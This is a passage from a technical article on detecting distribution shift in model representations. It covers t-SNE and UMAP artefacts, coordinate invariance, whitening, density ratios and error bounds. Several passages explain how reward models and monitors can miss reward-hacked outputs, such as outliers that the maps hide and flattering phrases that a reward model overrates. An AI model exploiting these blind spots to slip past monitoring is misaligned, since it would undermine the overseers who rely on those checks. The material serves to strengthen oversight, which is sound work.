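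These datasets are artificial, so the theorems do not show how often real representations mislead in this way. Many researchers also reduce the vectors with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots for data with very different silhouette scores. High-dimensional data come close to the problem case without deliberate construction. When Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension grew, but the plots barely changed.

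Adding a constant to every squared distance preserves their order, so each text keeps the same nearest neighbours. Two separate clusters can therefore be evidence that a classifier could tell the outputs from the labelled texts, but not that the outputs are far from those texts. Bergam and colleagues accept that ignoring a constant may even help, because independent noise in many dimensions adds a similar amount to every squared distance.

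However, the amounts are only similar, and their differences can hide a real shift. Nearest-neighbour distances barely change when outputs shift by five standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions, so the t-SNE map would probably mix the outputs with the training data. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) reports three real datasets with known clusters that t-SNE failed to show at any perplexity tried from 10 to 150.

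Adding a single text can change a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters clearly until they added one point at the overall mean. With unit variance in each dimension, two random points from the same cluster are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the cluster's mean. A point near the middle can therefore be the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, which pulls them together in the plot. A bland stock reply could conceivably have this effect among a model's outputs. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters.

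### Hidden outliers

t-SNE also hides texts that are far from all the others. Suppose that one output moves a distance h along a direction in which no other text varies. This adds h² to its squared distance from every other text, and the same cancellation applies. Whether h is 10 or 10,000, the output picks the same neighbours with the same probabilities. The other texts become less likely to pick it, but its total similarity, Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, cannot fall below 1/(2n), which is half the average for all texts. If its point were far away on the map, its map similarities would be close to zero, so the algorithm would pull it back.

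Van der Maaten and Hinton included this minimum because without it an outlier's position on the map would hardly affect the mismatch and would be almost arbitrary. Bergam and colleagues prove that the minimum also limits how isolated an outlier can appear. They measure isolation as the width of the empty gap between the outlier and the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1 if the diameter is less than 1). On a t-SNE map with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2.

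They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay outside the range of the rest. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the others. In another test, they added 1,100 distant outliers to 2,225 BBC news articles that form five topic clusters, so that outliers made up a third of the data. The t-SNE plot placed the outliers in the existing clusters, which looked as clear as before. UMAP also hid outliers, often placing them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE tended to put them at the edges.

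A small group of unusual outputs has the same problem. If ten outputs share a new trick and the perplexity is 30, each has only nine others like it. The algorithm must widen each output's Gaussian until labelled texts also count as neighbours, which pulls the group towards them.

For reward models and monitors, hidden outliers are a worse problem than exaggerated clusters. Someone who sees two separate clusters will probably investigate, and a measurement in the original space can show that the gap is small. If the colours mix, they may stop there and miss the outputs furthest from the labelled data, where there is least reason to trust the score. Reinforcement learning can also turn a few such outputs into many if the reward model mistakenly scores them highly.

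PCA plots can leave out most of the variance in the data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, used PCA to plot language-model vectors of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs. The first two principal components captured only 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a blurred cloud. An outlier in any of the remaining directions would not have stood out.

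### Settings and sample sizes

Van der Maaten and Hinton describe t-SNE results as fairly robust to perplexity, but later work found exceptions. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, a perplexity of 2 produced what looked like distinct clusters. UMAP plots can also show apparent structure in noise, particularly with small samples and few neighbours. Too low a perplexity can also break up real groups. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a dataset whose eight classes each split into several clusters at the common default perplexity of 30. The estimated best perplexity was 606 for the whole dataset and 1,331 for one of the classes.

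The right perplexity also depends on the sample size. With three clusters of 50 points each, Wattenberg and colleagues found that a perplexity of 50 gave a good impression of the distances between the clusters. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried did. A developer who plots 500 outputs one week and 5,000 the next may therefore see the plot change even if the model hasn't changed.

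t-SNE can settle into many different arrangements depending on where the points start. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that the placement of isolated clusters depends mostly on the random start. They recommend starting from the first two principal components, which makes the result reproducible and preserves more of the large-scale layout. But in one of their datasets, several rare and very distinct clusters still ended up in the middle of the map. *UMAP* reports that UMAP layouts change less than t-SNE layouts when computed on only part of a dataset. This stability doesn't ensure that outliers will be visible.

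If the two sets differ in size, the colours are harder to interpret. With 10,000 labelled texts and 200 outputs from the same distribution, only about 2% of an output's neighbours are other outputs, compared with half when the sets are the same size, and the outputs appear as scattered dots. The larger set can also cover the smaller one if the software draws the larger set last. Plotting equal-sized random samples from both sets, with the points in random order, avoids both problems.

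### One map or two

Most comparisons require a single map fitted to the training data and model outputs together. Two separate maps have no common coordinates because rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change the objective that t-SNE minimizes, so a cluster at the top left of one need not correspond to a cluster at the top left of the other. In a joint map, however, every position depends on all the texts, so the labelled texts also move when a developer adds new outputs and fits the map again.

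Kobak and Berens describe a way to add new items to the first map without changing it. They find a new item's ten nearest neighbours in the original space and place the item at the median of those neighbours' positions on the map. This works when the map already contains similar items, as they assume. An output that resembles nothing in the labelled set still lands among the labelled texts, so the map doesn't show that the output differs from them. They also use these positions as the starting point for a new map of the second dataset, which gives the two maps similar layouts and makes them easier to compare by eye.

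### What the plots are good for

De Bodt and colleagues defend such plots as a way to form hypotheses. They compare the plots to microscopes, which can reveal things nobody was looking for, and cite examples that exposed duplicated samples, wrong labels and a cluster of retracted papers. On their Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE and UMAP both showed recognisable topics, such as mathematics and video games. Across four datasets, t-SNE preserved nearest neighbours better than the five other methods they tried.

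A t-SNE plot can lose much of the neighbour structure. On simulated data with 15 clusters in 50 dimensions, Kobak and Berens found that default t-SNE kept only 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, although it showed all 15 clusters. De Bodt and colleagues advise reporting this percentage when a plot is important to an argument, and they advise against further analysis of the two-dimensional positions. An MMD or a classifier accuracy computed from those positions would therefore be a poor measure of shift.

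A developer might notice a cluster made up almost entirely of outputs, read some of them and find that they all open with the same flattering phrase. The model may have started to overuse this phrase. The developer can test this without the map by counting the phrase in the labelled set and in a fresh batch of outputs. To find out whether the cluster is also unusual in the original space, the developer can measure each output's distance to its nearest labelled texts and compare it with the same distance for held-out labelled texts. This check is worth running even when the colours mix, because the map may hide outliers.

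Repeating the plot with other perplexities and starting positions shows which features depend on the settings. A null split, which colours the two halves of the labelled set differently, shows what the plot looks like without a shift. It should use the same settings and sample sizes as the real comparison. If one half seems to have its own clusters, similar clusters in the real plot are weak evidence of a shift. Well-mixed halves don't show that the plot would reveal a real shift, so the developer can also add a few texts known to be far from the labelled set and see whether they stand out.

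## How the results change when the coordinates change

In the two-batch example, batch A has moved further than batch B by plain distance and Fréchet distance, but B has moved further by Mahalanobis distance and classifier accuracy. The rankings differ because the measures treat the scale of each axis differently. If the network multiplied the second coordinate of every vector by 10, B's mean would be 10 away from the labelled mean and A's would still be 2 away, so B would also have moved further by plain distance. Whether the network could just as well have used that scale depends on where in the network the vectors come from.

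### Why the coordinates are partly arbitrary

The rescaling that Steck and colleagues describe for recommender systems also works inside a neural network, where it can mix coordinates as well as scale each one separately. If the next step multiplies a layer's vector h by a weight matrix W, replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the behavior of the rest of the network unchanged.

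In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) changed the coordinates before the last layer of two small image classifiers. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two images' representations changed by an average of 0.13 in a classifier of handwritten digits and 0.05 in a classifier of photographs. In both networks, each image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

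Training a reward model also does not determine the origin of its representation space. Adding the same vector to every representation adds the same constant to every score from a linear head, and the training loss depends only on differences between scores.

### Where normalisation limits the freedom

Between the layers of a transformer, fewer coordinate changes leave the model's outputs the same. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other language models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its *gain*. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect the division. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that rotating all the vectors that pass between layers doesn't change the outputs if the weights are adjusted to match. The rotation has to be the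 same throughout the network because each layer adds its result to the vector it received.

Their proof first moves the gains into the next layer's weights. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay where they are and differ between coordinates, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. LayerNorm, an older step, also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this gives a special role to the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Most rotations would move that direction, so Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm networks to RMSNorm before rotating them.

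Just after a normalisation step, a single axis can be rescaled without changing the model's outputs. For example, multiplying the final normalisation step's gain for one coordinate by ten and dividing the output head's weights for that coordinate by ten leaves every score the same. This generally doesn't work between layers, because stretching one axis there changes the length that RMSNorm divides by. The relative scales of the axes are therefore arbitrary in vectors recorded just after normalisation, but much less so in vectors recorded between layers. The overall scale is arbitrary in both places.

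### Which measures survive which change

The table below shows how a measure responds when the developer applies the same change of coordinates to the labelled set and the outputs, then recomputes the measure, including any means and covariances. "Same" means the value does not change. "Order" means the value changes but the ranking of batches or texts does not. "No" means even the ranking can change.

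| Measure | Moving the origin | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Stretching one axis | Invertible nonlinear map | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | No | Same | Same | No | No | Angles from the origin survive only rotation and uniform scaling |
| Euclidean distance | Same | Same | Order | No | No | Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by one factor, but stretching does not |
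| MMD, fixed bandwidth | Same | Same | No | No | No | Distances grow but the bandwidth does not |
| MMD, median bandwidth | Same | Same | Same | No | No | The bandwidth grows with the distances |
| Fréchet distance | Same | Same | Order | No | No | Uniform scaling multiplies it by the square of the factor |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same | Same | Same | Same | No | The standard deviations change along with the vectors |
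| Raw density | Same | Same | Order | Order | No | A linear map changes all volumes by one factor, but a nonlinear map does not |
| Density ratio | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | The change in volume affects both densities equally and cancels |
| Accuracy of an ideal classifier | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same | The classifier can undo any invertible map |
| t-SNE map | Same | Same | Same | No | No | It depends only on distances, and its widths adjust to their scale |

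Uniform scaling alone can reverse an MMD result when the bandwidth is fixed. In the two-batch example, multiplying every coordinate by 10 while keeping s = 2 is equivalent to using s = 0.2 on the original vectors, which changes the batch with the larger MMD from A to B. For t-SNE, Bergam and colleagues prove results about both uniform scaling and adding a constant.

The entries for Mahalanobis distance assume a full covariance matrix. With shrinkage, stretching an axis changes the distance. With a diagonal covariance matrix, rotation changes the distance but stretching an axis does not. Changing the coordinates can also affect a real classifier, unlike an ideal one. For example, if its training penalises large weights, stretching an axis can change its accuracy.

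### Whitening the two batches

*Whitening* is the linear change of coordinates that gives a reference set a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. For the labelled set in the example, it means subtracting 10 from the first coordinate and then dividing the coordinates by 2 and 0.2. Both batches go through the same change:

| | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the labelled set | (10, 0) | (0, 0) |
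| Mean of batch A | (12, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mean of batch B | (10, 1) | (0, 5) |
| Euclidean distances of A and B | 2 and 1 | 1 and 5 |
| Fréchet distances of A and B | 4 and 1 | 1 and 25 |
| Mahalanobis distances of A and B | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |

After whitening, Euclidean distances always equal Mahalanobis distances, and *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) gives a short proof. If the covariance matrix is Σ = CCᵀ, then (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y) = |C⁻¹(x − y)|², and multiplying by C⁻¹ whitens the data. Whitening also gives both axes the same standard deviation, so MMD now places B further away than A at every bandwidth.

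*A note on the f-divergences between multivariate location-scale families* (2022) shows that the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. This divergence is 0.5 for batch A and 12.5 for batch B. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves that applying the same smooth invertible map to both distributions doesn't change the KL divergence or related measures. Batch B therefore has a higher KL divergence than batch A after any such change of coordinates.

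The result still depends on the set that defines the whitening. If a developer computes the whitening from the labelled set pooled with an equally large batch, the Euclidean distances are 0.89 for A and 1.86 for B. Moving the batch further away also increases the pooled variance, so this distance stays below 2 however far the batch moves.

### Why low density cannot define an anomaly

A nonlinear map can stretch one region of the space and squeeze another, which lowers the density in the first and raises it in the second.

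In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the principle that whether an item is unusual should not depend on how someone encodes it. Given unlimited data, a detector should therefore flag the same items after any continuous invertible change of coordinates. A detector based on density fails this requirement even if its density estimate is perfect.

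In one dimension, the proof replaces each value with the share of the distribution that lies below it. If the labelled values follow a bell curve, the mean becomes 0.5 and a value four standard deviations above it becomes 0.99997. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 at both points. In higher dimensions, the proof does this one coordinate at a time, using each coordinate's distribution given the earlier ones. Every labelled item then has the same density, so no density threshold can separate the rare ones from the common ones. The typicality test fails too, because every item has the average log-density.

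Other maps can give the items almost any densities by changing a single coordinate. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of a normal item and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting the vectors to a standard Gaussian, as a normalizing flow does, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Density can also mislead in ordinary coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image in which almost all pixels are close to black and about one in a thousand is white. The dark colours are spread over a thousand times the volume of the white ones, so both have about the same density. A person would probably call the white pixels unusual, but a density threshold picks out one particular shade of dark grey.

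The maps in the proofs are artificial, and linear changes that a single layer's weights can undo never alter a ranking by density. However, each layer of a network is a nonlinear function of the one before, so the density ranking of texts could differ between two layers even if both contain the same information about every text. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anyone who uses density to find anomalies is assuming that the coordinates suit the task, and should justify that assumption.

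### Density ratios

Dividing one density by another removes this problem. If an invertible map f turns the densities p and q into p′ and q′, it changes the volume around x by the same factor for both, so

p(x)/q(x) = p′(f(x))/q′(f(x)),

as Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) prove in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*. When a developer compares two sets, the outputs supply the second density. To flag single outputs without such a set, the developer has to choose a background distribution, as with the relative Mahalanobis distance. Le Lan and Dinh describe this choice as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

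The main difficulty is estimating the density ratio. A classifier that gives x the probability c of coming from the labelled set implies a ratio of c/(1 − c), but this estimate can be very inaccurate when the two sets barely overlap. Choi and colleagues illustrate this using two normal distributions with unit variance and means m and −m. The log of the true ratio is 2mx. If the samples do not overlap, logistic regression can separate them perfectly, and its fit keeps improving as its weight grows towards infinity instead of settling at 2m. The number of samples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with m².

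Batch B's mean is five standard deviations from the labelled mean, so about one vector in 160 lies beyond the midpoint between the two. With a few hundred texts per set, there will usually be some such vectors. If the batch were ten standard deviations away, only one vector in 3.5 million would lie beyond the midpoint.

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that estimates from classifiers typically work well up to a KL divergence of about 20. For Gaussians with equal covariance, that is a Mahalanobis distance of 6.3. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation along every direction already gives a distance of 6.4. More data helps little. In the paper's toy example, the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

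To remedy this, Choi and colleagues train a normalizing flow on both sets together and estimate the ratio from the flow's outputs. The flow leaves the true ratio unchanged but brings the two sets closer together, which made the estimates more accurate in their tests.

### When the representation discards the shift

Density ratios and ideal classifiers are invariant only if the map is invertible. If a network gives different texts the same vector, a shift can disappear completely.

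*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a two-dimensional example that can be adapted to answers. Suppose half the answers in a labelled set are short and correct and half are long and wrong, while half the outputs are long and correct and half are short and wrong. If the representation encodes only length, both sets are half short and half long, so no measure detects a shift. A head that has learned to classify short answers as correct makes no mistakes on the labelled set but is wrong about every output. If the representation encodes only correctness, the two sets again have the same distribution, but a head trained on that representation makes no mistakes on either set. Unlabelled vectors are not enough to tell which case applies.

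Training can cause a representation to lose information needed to detect a shift. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) consider classifiers trained on data from a single domain, such as medical images. A feature that all the training images share, such as being an X-ray, does not help distinguish the classes. They prove that a representation that keeps only what the labels require will discard such features, even though those features would reveal an image from another domain. Real training does not discard all of this information, but the effect can still be large. A detector using such a classifier, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary medical images, also accepted 53% of handwritten digits.

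Starting from a pretrained network did not prevent this. After fine-tuning on single-domain data, one such network still accepted 38.9% of images from other domains. A pretrained network without fine-tuning accepted only 0.9% of them, but it accepted 79.7% of images of new classes from the same domain. Yang and colleagues therefore use both networks, checking the domain first with the pretrained one. For a reward model trained only on English comparisons, the equivalent would be to compare the texts in the original language model's representations as well as in the reward model's own.

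The measured shift depends on the layer. The vectors of all tokens at one layer are together a function of those at the layer before, so an ideal classifier that uses all of them to tell training data from model outputs can become less accurate from layer to layer but never more accurate. An ideal classifier that uses only one token's vector can become more accurate, because that vector can pick up information from earlier tokens at each layer. The distance between training data and outputs can rise or fall in either case.

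*TrustMix* (2026) reports that, in deeper networks, Mahalanobis distance works better with intermediate layers than with the last layer alone, which is consistent with the results of Postels and colleagues on early layers. The paper averages the distance over several layers, including all 12 blocks of an image transformer. Averaging is reasonable for Mahalanobis distances because they are in units of standard deviations at every layer. If the distances were Euclidean, the layers with the longest vectors would dominate the average.

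### Whether invariance is always desirable

Researchers disagree about how much invariance a measure should have. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, cites earlier work that favours invariance to all invertible linear maps because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* and prefer measures that are invariant only to rotation and uniform scaling. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of each direction, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. The scales therefore contain information, even if a network with different scales could make the same predictions.

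"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" proves that a measure unchanged by every invertible linear map is useless when there are no more examples than dimensions. The proof concerns comparisons between networks, but the reasoning also applies to distribution shift. Some invertible linear map can turn any 1,000 linearly independent vectors in 4,096 dimensions into any other 1,000. Such a measure must therefore give the same value for every labelled set and batch that together contain 1,000 linearly independent vectors.

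Whitening causes a related problem because it gives every direction the same variance, including directions in which the labelled vectors vary only through noise. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effect on 5,000 captioned photographs. The leading directions accounted for 66–69% of the vectors' squared length before whitening and 9–27% afterwards. The length of a whitened vector was still useful for ranking, and its correlation with a separate density estimate was 0.80. But the length varied about six to eight times as much across six image encoders as it would for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, so thresholds based on a Gaussian were wrong by orders of magnitude.

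*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) calculates the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that together account for 95% or 99% of the variance. In 22 of 24 comparisons across three image encoders and four datasets, this detected unfamiliar images better than both Euclidean distance and the full Mahalanobis distance. But in the two-batch example, the first axis alone accounts for just over 99% of the variance, so the method would keep only that axis and miss batch B's shift. A direction's variance alone therefore does not show whether it contains noise or a useful signal.

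The head provides some of the missing information. When the mean vector moves by δ, the average score of a linear head with weights w changes by w·δ. This change is the same under every linear change of coordinates, because the weights change to compensate. With weights of (1, 0), for example, the average score rises by 2 for batch A and stays the same for batch B. After whitening, the weights become (2, 0) and the changes in score are the same.

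### How much whitening changes real results

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured how often whitening changes a study's conclusions. They used ten standard tests of bias in word vectors, each of which uses cosines to measure whether one group of words is closer than another to, for example, pleasant words rather than unpleasant ones. They ran every test on seven models, before and after whitening with up to 100,000 samples from Wikipedia text. They first added 0.001 to every variance to avoid magnifying the weakest directions too much.

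Whitening cut the average cosine between random vectors from 0.997 to 0.001 in GPT-2, and from 0.821 to 0.002 in BERT. Of the 70 test results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Some results also changed direction. In GPT-2's original vectors, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were (effect size −0.87), but after whitening, instruments were closer (1.05). The average cosine before whitening poorly predicted which models' results would change. RoBERTa's was 0.954, yet only one of its ten results gained or lost significance.

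To check which coordinates were better, Ono and colleagues compared cosines with human ratings of similarity. On one set of word pairs, whitening raised GPT-2's correlation with the ratings from 0.263 to 0.620. On sentence pairs, it lowered BERT's correlation from 0.633 to 0.578 and also lowered those of two contrastively trained models. Whether whitening helped therefore depended on the model and task, and they needed the human ratings to tell.

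## Whether a larger measured shift means more errors

Suppose that every item in the two-batch example is harmless, so that every alarm is a false alarm. The labelled set has mean (10, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, and the means of batches A and B are (12, 0) and (10, 1). One linear monitor raises an alarm when the second coordinate is above 0.4, and another does so when the first coordinate is above 14. Each threshold is two standard deviations above the labelled mean. The false-alarm rates are as follows:

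| Monitor | Labelled set | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate above 0.4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 99.9% |
| First coordinate above 14 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

MMD, Fréchet distance and Mahalanobis distance depend only on the vectors, so each gives a batch the same value for both monitors. Ranking B as further away than A is wrong for the monitor that reads the first coordinate, and the opposite ranking is wrong for the monitor that reads the second. A measure that ignores the head therefore can't predict both monitors' errors, however much data it uses.

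### Movement along the head's weights

A linear head's scores change only with movement along its weight vector w, and in a high-dimensional space most of a shift may lie in other directions. Suppose the labelled vectors have unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions and no correlations, and a monitor's threshold is again two standard deviations above the average score. A shift of five standard deviations along w, which is a Mahalanobis distance of 5, raises the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 99.9%. A shift with the same Mahalanobis distance in a random direction typically moves the scores by only 5/√4096, or about 0.08, standard deviations, which changes the rate to about 2.7% or 1.9%, depending on the sign.

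Shifts of opposite sign can have the same distance but different effects on errors. If batch B's mean were (10, −1) instead of (10, 1), every measure discussed so far would give the same distance from the labelled set, but the monitor that uses the second coordinate would raise practically no false alarms. Accuracy can also rise after a real shift. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted incomes from 1994 US census data on men was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women.

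Movement along w shows how the scores change, which a developer can also see from the scores themselves, but not whether the new scores are right. If every item in batch A were harmful instead of harmless, the monitor that reads the second coordinate would give the same scores and miss 97.7% of the items. So a batch can have many errors even if it hasn't moved along w. *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitoring system for toxicity filters, combines overall drift, drift in a subspace associated with harm, and signs of risk from the model itself.

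For a reward model, whether a shift causes errors also depends on how developers use the scores. If a shift adds the same vector to the representations of both responses in a pair, a linear head's two scores change by the same amount. For example, if the scores were 4 and 2 and the shift adds 3 to each, they become 7 and 5. The reward model still ranks the same response higher, with the same preference probability of 0.88. But a filter that keeps only responses scoring above 4.5 would reject both before the shift and keep both after it.

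Comparing the differences between the two vectors in each pair is therefore a better way to forecast ranking errors than comparing single responses. Rankings go wrong when one response moves along w without becoming better. This happens, for example, if a policy adds a flattering phrase to some of its responses and the reward model overrates the phrase.

### An upper limit on the error

Distance does have a proven link to error, but a loose one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a classifier h that comes from some family H, such as all linear classifiers. Let ε_S(h) be its error rate on the distribution of the labelled set and ε_T(h) its error rate on the new distribution. They prove that

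ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The distance d(S, T) is related to the A-distance. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two classifiers disagree on labelled items and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of ε_S and ε_T that any single classifier in H can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. On the new items, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the new items than on the labelled ones. On the labelled items, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

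The two-batch example shows how little the bound may reveal. Take the family of monitors that raise an alarm when the second coordinate is above some threshold, and let all items in batch B be harmless. Here λ is practically zero, because a monitor with a very high threshold makes almost no errors on either set, and ½ d(S, T) is 0.988. Two monitors from this family compare as follows:

| Threshold | Error on labelled set | Upper limit for batch B | Actual error on batch B |
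|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 101% | 99.9% |
| 2 | Almost 0 | 98.8% | 0.00003% |

The distance and λ are the same in both rows. The limit covers even the worst pair of classifiers in the family, and the monitor with a threshold of 2 is far from that case. A large error is therefore possible when the distance is large, but the distance doesn't make it likely.

A small distance is reassuring only if λ is small too, and nobody can compute λ without labels for the new items. In the earlier example of a representation that encodes only the length of an answer, the distance is 0 although the head is wrong about every output. The bound still holds because any rule based on length that lowers the error on one set raises it equally on the other, so λ is 1. Ben-David and colleagues state that when λ is large, one cannot expect training on the labelled set alone to give a good classifier for the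 new data.

Estimating the distance from a sample adds another term to the bound. With m unlabelled items from each distribution, this term is

4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the family is, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For linear classifiers in 4,096 dimensions, v is 4,097. With 10,000 texts from each distribution the extra term is about 11, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take about 260 million texts from each. The bound explains why keeping two distributions close can help, but it's useless as a forecast for a particular probe.

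### Predicting the accuracy of image classifiers

Distances might still predict errors in practice, even if theory doesn't guarantee it. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues ran an early large test of this in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). They took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tried to predict their accuracy on other image sets without using those sets' labels.

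The study first measured the distance between ordinary ImageNet images and artificially corrupted ones, such as blurred copies, usually in the representations that the classifier's last layer receives. It then fit a linear regression relating each distance to the resulting loss of accuracy, and used the regression to predict accuracy on six natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches. It repeated this for 12 network architectures.

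They also tried two methods based on the classifier's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. The first uses average confidence directly as the prediction of accuracy, but many classifiers are overconfident. The second uses the *difference of confidences*, which is the average confidence on ordinary images minus the average on the new ones, so a constant amount of overconfidence cancels out. Suppose a classifier labels 76% of ordinary images correctly with an average confidence of 0.80, and its average confidence on sketches is 0.55. The first method predicts 55% accuracy on the sketches. The second predicts 51% if accuracy falls by the same 0.25 as confidence. In their main version, Guillory and colleagues fitted the relation between the drops in confidence and accuracy by regression, as they did for the distances.

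The average errors in predicted accuracy, where 0.10 means ten percentage points, were as follows:

| Prediction | Natural shifts | New kinds of corruption | Adversarially chosen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays the same | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Average confidence | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.476 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.389 |

On natural shifts, MMD had an average error of 0.10, far better than assuming no change but no better than average confidence, which requires neither a regression nor a distance measure. Using the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two image sets apart was not significantly better than assuming no change.

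Distances did much better when the new shifts resembled those used to fit the regression. On types of corruption not used to fit the regression, Fréchet distance had an error of 0.039, the same as the difference of confidences. A relation between distance and accuracy can therefore hold for one type of shift and not transfer to another. For example, a developer who learned this relation by adding typos to labelled responses would have little reason to trust it after reinforcement learning had changed the model's style.

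The adversarial images are unaltered photographs that researchers selected using a classifier's predictions, to make a test set on which ImageNet classifiers fail. Every distance-based prediction was significantly worse on these images than average confidence, and the difference of confidences was still off by 39 percentage points. Fitting the regressions on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced that error only to 29 points. This may be the most relevant of the three tests for a reward model, because reinforcement learning also selects for outputs that the reward model gets wrong.

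The difference of confidences predicted less accurately than average confidence did for two of the eight corruptions, both types of blur. It also helped less with classifiers trained on corrupted images, perhaps because the corruptions used for the regression were a smaller shift for them.

### The same distance with different accuracy

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, looked for cases where distance and accuracy come apart. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested it on corrupted versions of the images. Two pairs of corrupted sets show the problem:

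| Measure | Distance from training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 223.36 and 224.04 | 61.06% and 46.99% |
| MMD | 87.63 and 88.35 | 66.53% and 47.73% |

In one of the examples that Xie and colleagues picked out, Fréchet distance rose by 0.3% while accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. This is compatible with the good result for Fréchet distance in Guillory and colleagues' test, because the examples were hand-picked and a prediction that is off by four points on average can be off by much more in single cases. However, someone deciding whether to trust one reward model on one batch needs the prediction to be accurate for that batch.

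One reason that Xie and colleagues give is that a classifier may be insensitive to the features that shifted. Their alternative, the *dispersion score*, uses the classifier's own predictions. They group the new images by predicted class and measure how far each group's mean lies from the overall mean:

log( Σⱼ mⱼ |μⱼ − μ|² / (k − 1) ),

where group j has mⱼ images and mean μⱼ, μ is the mean of all the new images, and k is the number of classes. A high score means that the classes are well separated. In a linear regression, the score explained 97% of the variance in accuracy across the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, and it requires no access to the training data. How tightly each group clustered around its own mean was not informative.

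The tests used only corruptions, which tend to blur the classes together. But if a policy learns to produce text that the reward model scores very highly, these reward-hacked outputs could form a distinct group far from the others. The dispersion score would then rise while accuracy fell. Xie and colleagues discuss adversarial data as a limitation.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A large shift can leave a classifier's error rate unchanged. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two Gaussian classes of unit variance, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The share of the class on the right falls from 70% to 30%, which moves the overall mean from (0.8, 0) to (−0.8, 0). Any of the usual measures would detect this shift with a modest sample. But a classifier that divides the classes where the first coordinate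 is zero misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate is the same before and after the shift.

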